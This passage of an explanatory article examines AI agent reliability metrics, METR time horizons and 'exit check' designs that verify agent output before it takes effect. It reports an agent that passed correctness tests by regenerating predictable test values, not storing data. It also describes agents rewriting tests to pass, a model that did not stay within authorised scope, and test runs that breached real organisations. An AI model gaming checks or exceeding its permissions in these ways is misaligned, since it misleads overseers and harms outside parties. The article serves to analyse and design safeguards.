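| Solves any task 60% of the time | 99% | 8% | about 0.23 |

The office could give the first agent the 60 tasks it can do and keep the other 40 for clerks, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work. However, an agent that fails every task every time also has an outcome consistency of 1.00, so the measure is of little use without the success rate.

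The flat trend in consistency may hide some progress. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but users can't set it for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Six of the 15 models were reasoning models, but none of the oldest four were. The comparison over time is therefore between early models run without random sampling and later models, several of which were run with it.

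### Faults, interfaces and paraphrases

The high scores for tool faults are less impressive than they look. The test starts a fault in 20 per cent of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the testing program then retries the call itself up to three times, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. The agent notices a fault only if all three retries fail, so the share of calls affected is

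0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2 per cent. An agent that makes ten calls per task would meet a fault in about 19 per cent of its tasks. Even if it gave up at the first error every time, it would still score about 0.81.

Nine in ten of these faults are also explicit failures, such as a timeout or a server error. The rest are truncated, malformed or empty responses. None is a wrong answer that looks plausible, which timeouts and circuit breakers can't detect either.

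The interface changes rename fields, wrap responses in an extra layer and reformat times and dates. For instance, "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM. On τ-bench, some dates switch to the American order, as they did for the day-first program. Most models handled these changes, which is an advance over a program that breaks when somebody renames a column. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out larger changes, such as a new version of an interface or a restructured database.

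Rewording the instructions did more damage, even though a person would hardly notice the difference. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times as a hurried user might, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. Most of the newer models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several fell markedly on GAIA. This is probably because the airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, while on the open web, which GAIA uses, a slightly different reading of the question can start a different search, and the error then grows.

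Some of the effect may come from paraphrases that change a question's difficulty. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. Another asks about the capital city where the tower is, which is a slightly different question. The paper's filter removed only formatting debris and texts under ten characters, so it would not catch changes like these.

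The overall score uses only the Brier score for predictability, which rises with accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50 per cent confidence scores 0.75. One that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and always states 90 per cent scores 0.91, but neither agent's confidence indicates which tasks it will fail. On τ-bench, most models' confidence distinguished failures from successes no better than chance.

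The formula also makes harm look milder than the judge rated it. GPT-4o, the judge, scored errors from 0 to 10 and was told to treat 6 to 8, the range for exposing personal data, as high. The formula labels that range "medium" and gives it half weight.

### When the weaker agent looks more robust

All three robustness measures divide accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, as the simplest score for distribution shift does. An agent whose accuracy falls from 40 to 38 per cent therefore scores higher (0.95) than one whose accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent (0.89).

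| Agent | Normal | Changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40% | 38% | 0.95 |
| Stronger | 90% | 80% | 0.89 |

The stronger agent completes more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one in the changed environment, but the weaker one looks more robust because its success rate falls less. Comparing failure rates instead would make the stronger agent look even worse, because its failures double from 10 to 20 per cent while the weaker agent's rise only from 60 to 62.

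The ratio measures only how much of its usual success an agent keeps. This suited Rabanser and colleagues, who wanted to separate reliability from capability. A buyer, however, usually needs to know whether the system still meets a requirement. If the office requires 75 per cent accuracy, the stronger agent passes in both environments and the weaker one in neither. Testers should therefore report both accuracies alongside the required level.

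The ratio also doesn't show changes that cancel out. If an agent fails ten tasks under changed conditions that it had solved before, but solves ten that it had failed, it still scores 1. With only 26 airline tasks, each is worth almost 4 percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### Later models and METR's time horizons

The study's newest model came out in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released much stronger models in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the finding of small gains may not hold for them. But more capable models can still be unreliable. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

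METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides another way to see the gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding usually. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five.

When METR first assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a much shorter 50 per cent horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80 per cent one, 32 minutes. By these estimates, which model was better depended on how often the user needed it to succeed, though the margins of error were wide and METR has since revised its set of tasks.

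METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 give b ≈ 0.58. Extending the curve to 99 per cent success gives tasks of about seven seconds. METR's tasks can't measure success that precisely, so nobody should take the figure literally, but a long horizon at 50 per cent clearly promises little to a user who needs 99.

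The stricter horizon has also been growing fast, doubling every 4.2 months according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). This is consistent with Rabanser and colleagues' findings, because a model can raise its horizon by solving tasks it never solved before while remaining just as erratic on those it solves sometimes.

Time horizons measure success on a fixed set of tasks under fixed conditions. METR doesn't rename the tools or reword the instructions halfway through, so even a very long 80 per cent horizon is not evidence that a model is robust to changes in its environment.

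### Checking a result before it takes effect

Engineers can also accept that a model's output varies and control what the output is allowed to do. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, call their version of this design a Deterministic Envelope. It has four parts:

input state → variation region → exit check → accepted state

The input state is an approved starting point. In the variation region, the model may call tools, change its approach and produce a different result on every run. The exit check compares the result with conditions that people set before the run. Only a result that meets those conditions becomes the accepted state, on which later work can build.

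Mandl and colleagues work through a change to payment software. A coding agent has to make the program reject invalid IBANs, the account numbers used for international payments. The input state is an approved version of the code and the written requirement. The agent then works on the code, and the exit check applies seven conditions:

- The program rejects invalid IBANs with the specified error code.
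- All older tests still pass.
- The change adds no outside library that is missing from the approved list.
- The program's public interface stays the same.
- A security scan finds no new problem of medium or higher severity.
- The agent has changed files only in the payments folder.
- The acceptance tests themselves are unchanged.

The last condition stops the agent from passing by rewriting the test, and the agent also has no permission to edit the tests.

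In the first of three imagined runs, the agent writes the check itself and meets all seven conditions. In the second it uses an unapproved library, so the exit check rejects the change even though it may work. The third run produces code with a different structure that also passes. Mandl and colleagues treat two results y and y′ as equivalent if

π(y) = π(y′)

where π picks out the properties that matter to later work, such as test results and new libraries. The first and third results are equivalent in this sense, so it doesn't matter which one the office gets.

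The weakness lies in choosing π. If the requirement doesn't mention IBANs typed in lower case, one run may accept them and another reject them, and both versions will pass the exit check. The check covers only the properties that somebody listed, so an unwritten assumption can get through it, just as American dates got through the first invoice program. Mandl and colleagues accept this and say their design ensures acceptable results but not the same result on every run.

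How much freedom to allow depends on how easily people can check a result and undo it. Their advice comes to this:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | Give the model wide freedom and accept results automatically | Accept results and review a sample, or review them later |
| Can't be undone | Apply a strict check before anything takes effect | Have a person approve it, or don't use a model at this point |

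Several products already have such boundaries. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate branch of the code and can't approve its own changes. OpenAI's Codex limits what the agent can access and asks for approval when the agent needs more access. Other designs use the language model only in advance, to write something that engineers validate and then run without the model, as Arya and colleagues did with their robot's rules.

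### Evidence for the checks, and their limits

Nobody has yet tested the Deterministic Envelope as a whole, but Mandl and colleagues summarise Dhage's experiments on individual controls, in which agents repeated regulated tasks. Restricting the agent to a fixed set of states, forcing its choice of tool and validating its final output had mixed effects on how repeatable the runs were. When the program also checked the format of the agent's plan before any tool call, the remaining variation disappeared in most configurations. The extra check's effect on speed varied between models.

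That result supports checking early, but it concerns repeatability, and a correctly formatted plan can still result in a payment to the wrong supplier. The robot experiment is better evidence that checks improve results, although its checker relied on an exact model of the map.

Where no test or formula can judge the result, developers may ask a second model to approve it. The exit check then becomes probabilistic itself, and Mandl and colleagues leave open when such a check can be relied on. If an agent makes a mistake in 5 per cent of tasks and the reviewing model misses 10 per cent of mistakes, independently, then

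0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

so one task in 200 ends in an accepted mistake. The calculation fails if both models share a blind spot. If each reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April, the reviewer will approve every one of those errors.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that adding more reviewing agents can't remove the risk when they all work from the same incomplete documents. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a program that stores and retrieves data. Its version ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test values were predictable, so the program generated them again on request. A second reviewer with the same requirements and test values would have had little reason to object.

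Other effects happen before any exit check. An agent working on a copy of the code can do little harm until somebody accepts its changes, and a database can cancel an unfinished transaction. But if the agent emails a supplier or sends a payment, rejecting its work later cannot undo that. Mandl and colleagues therefore want engineers to check such actions beforehand, isolate them or plan a remedy, such as asking for the money back.

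Isolation also relies on the assumption that tests cannot affect systems outside the test environment. This assumption was false for some misconfigured cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during those tests.

An assumption can also become false after the check runs. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that works until a graphics driver update leaves it with too little memory. They propose that people use evidence from deployment to revise the requirements and the description of the environment, and then have the agents redo the work.
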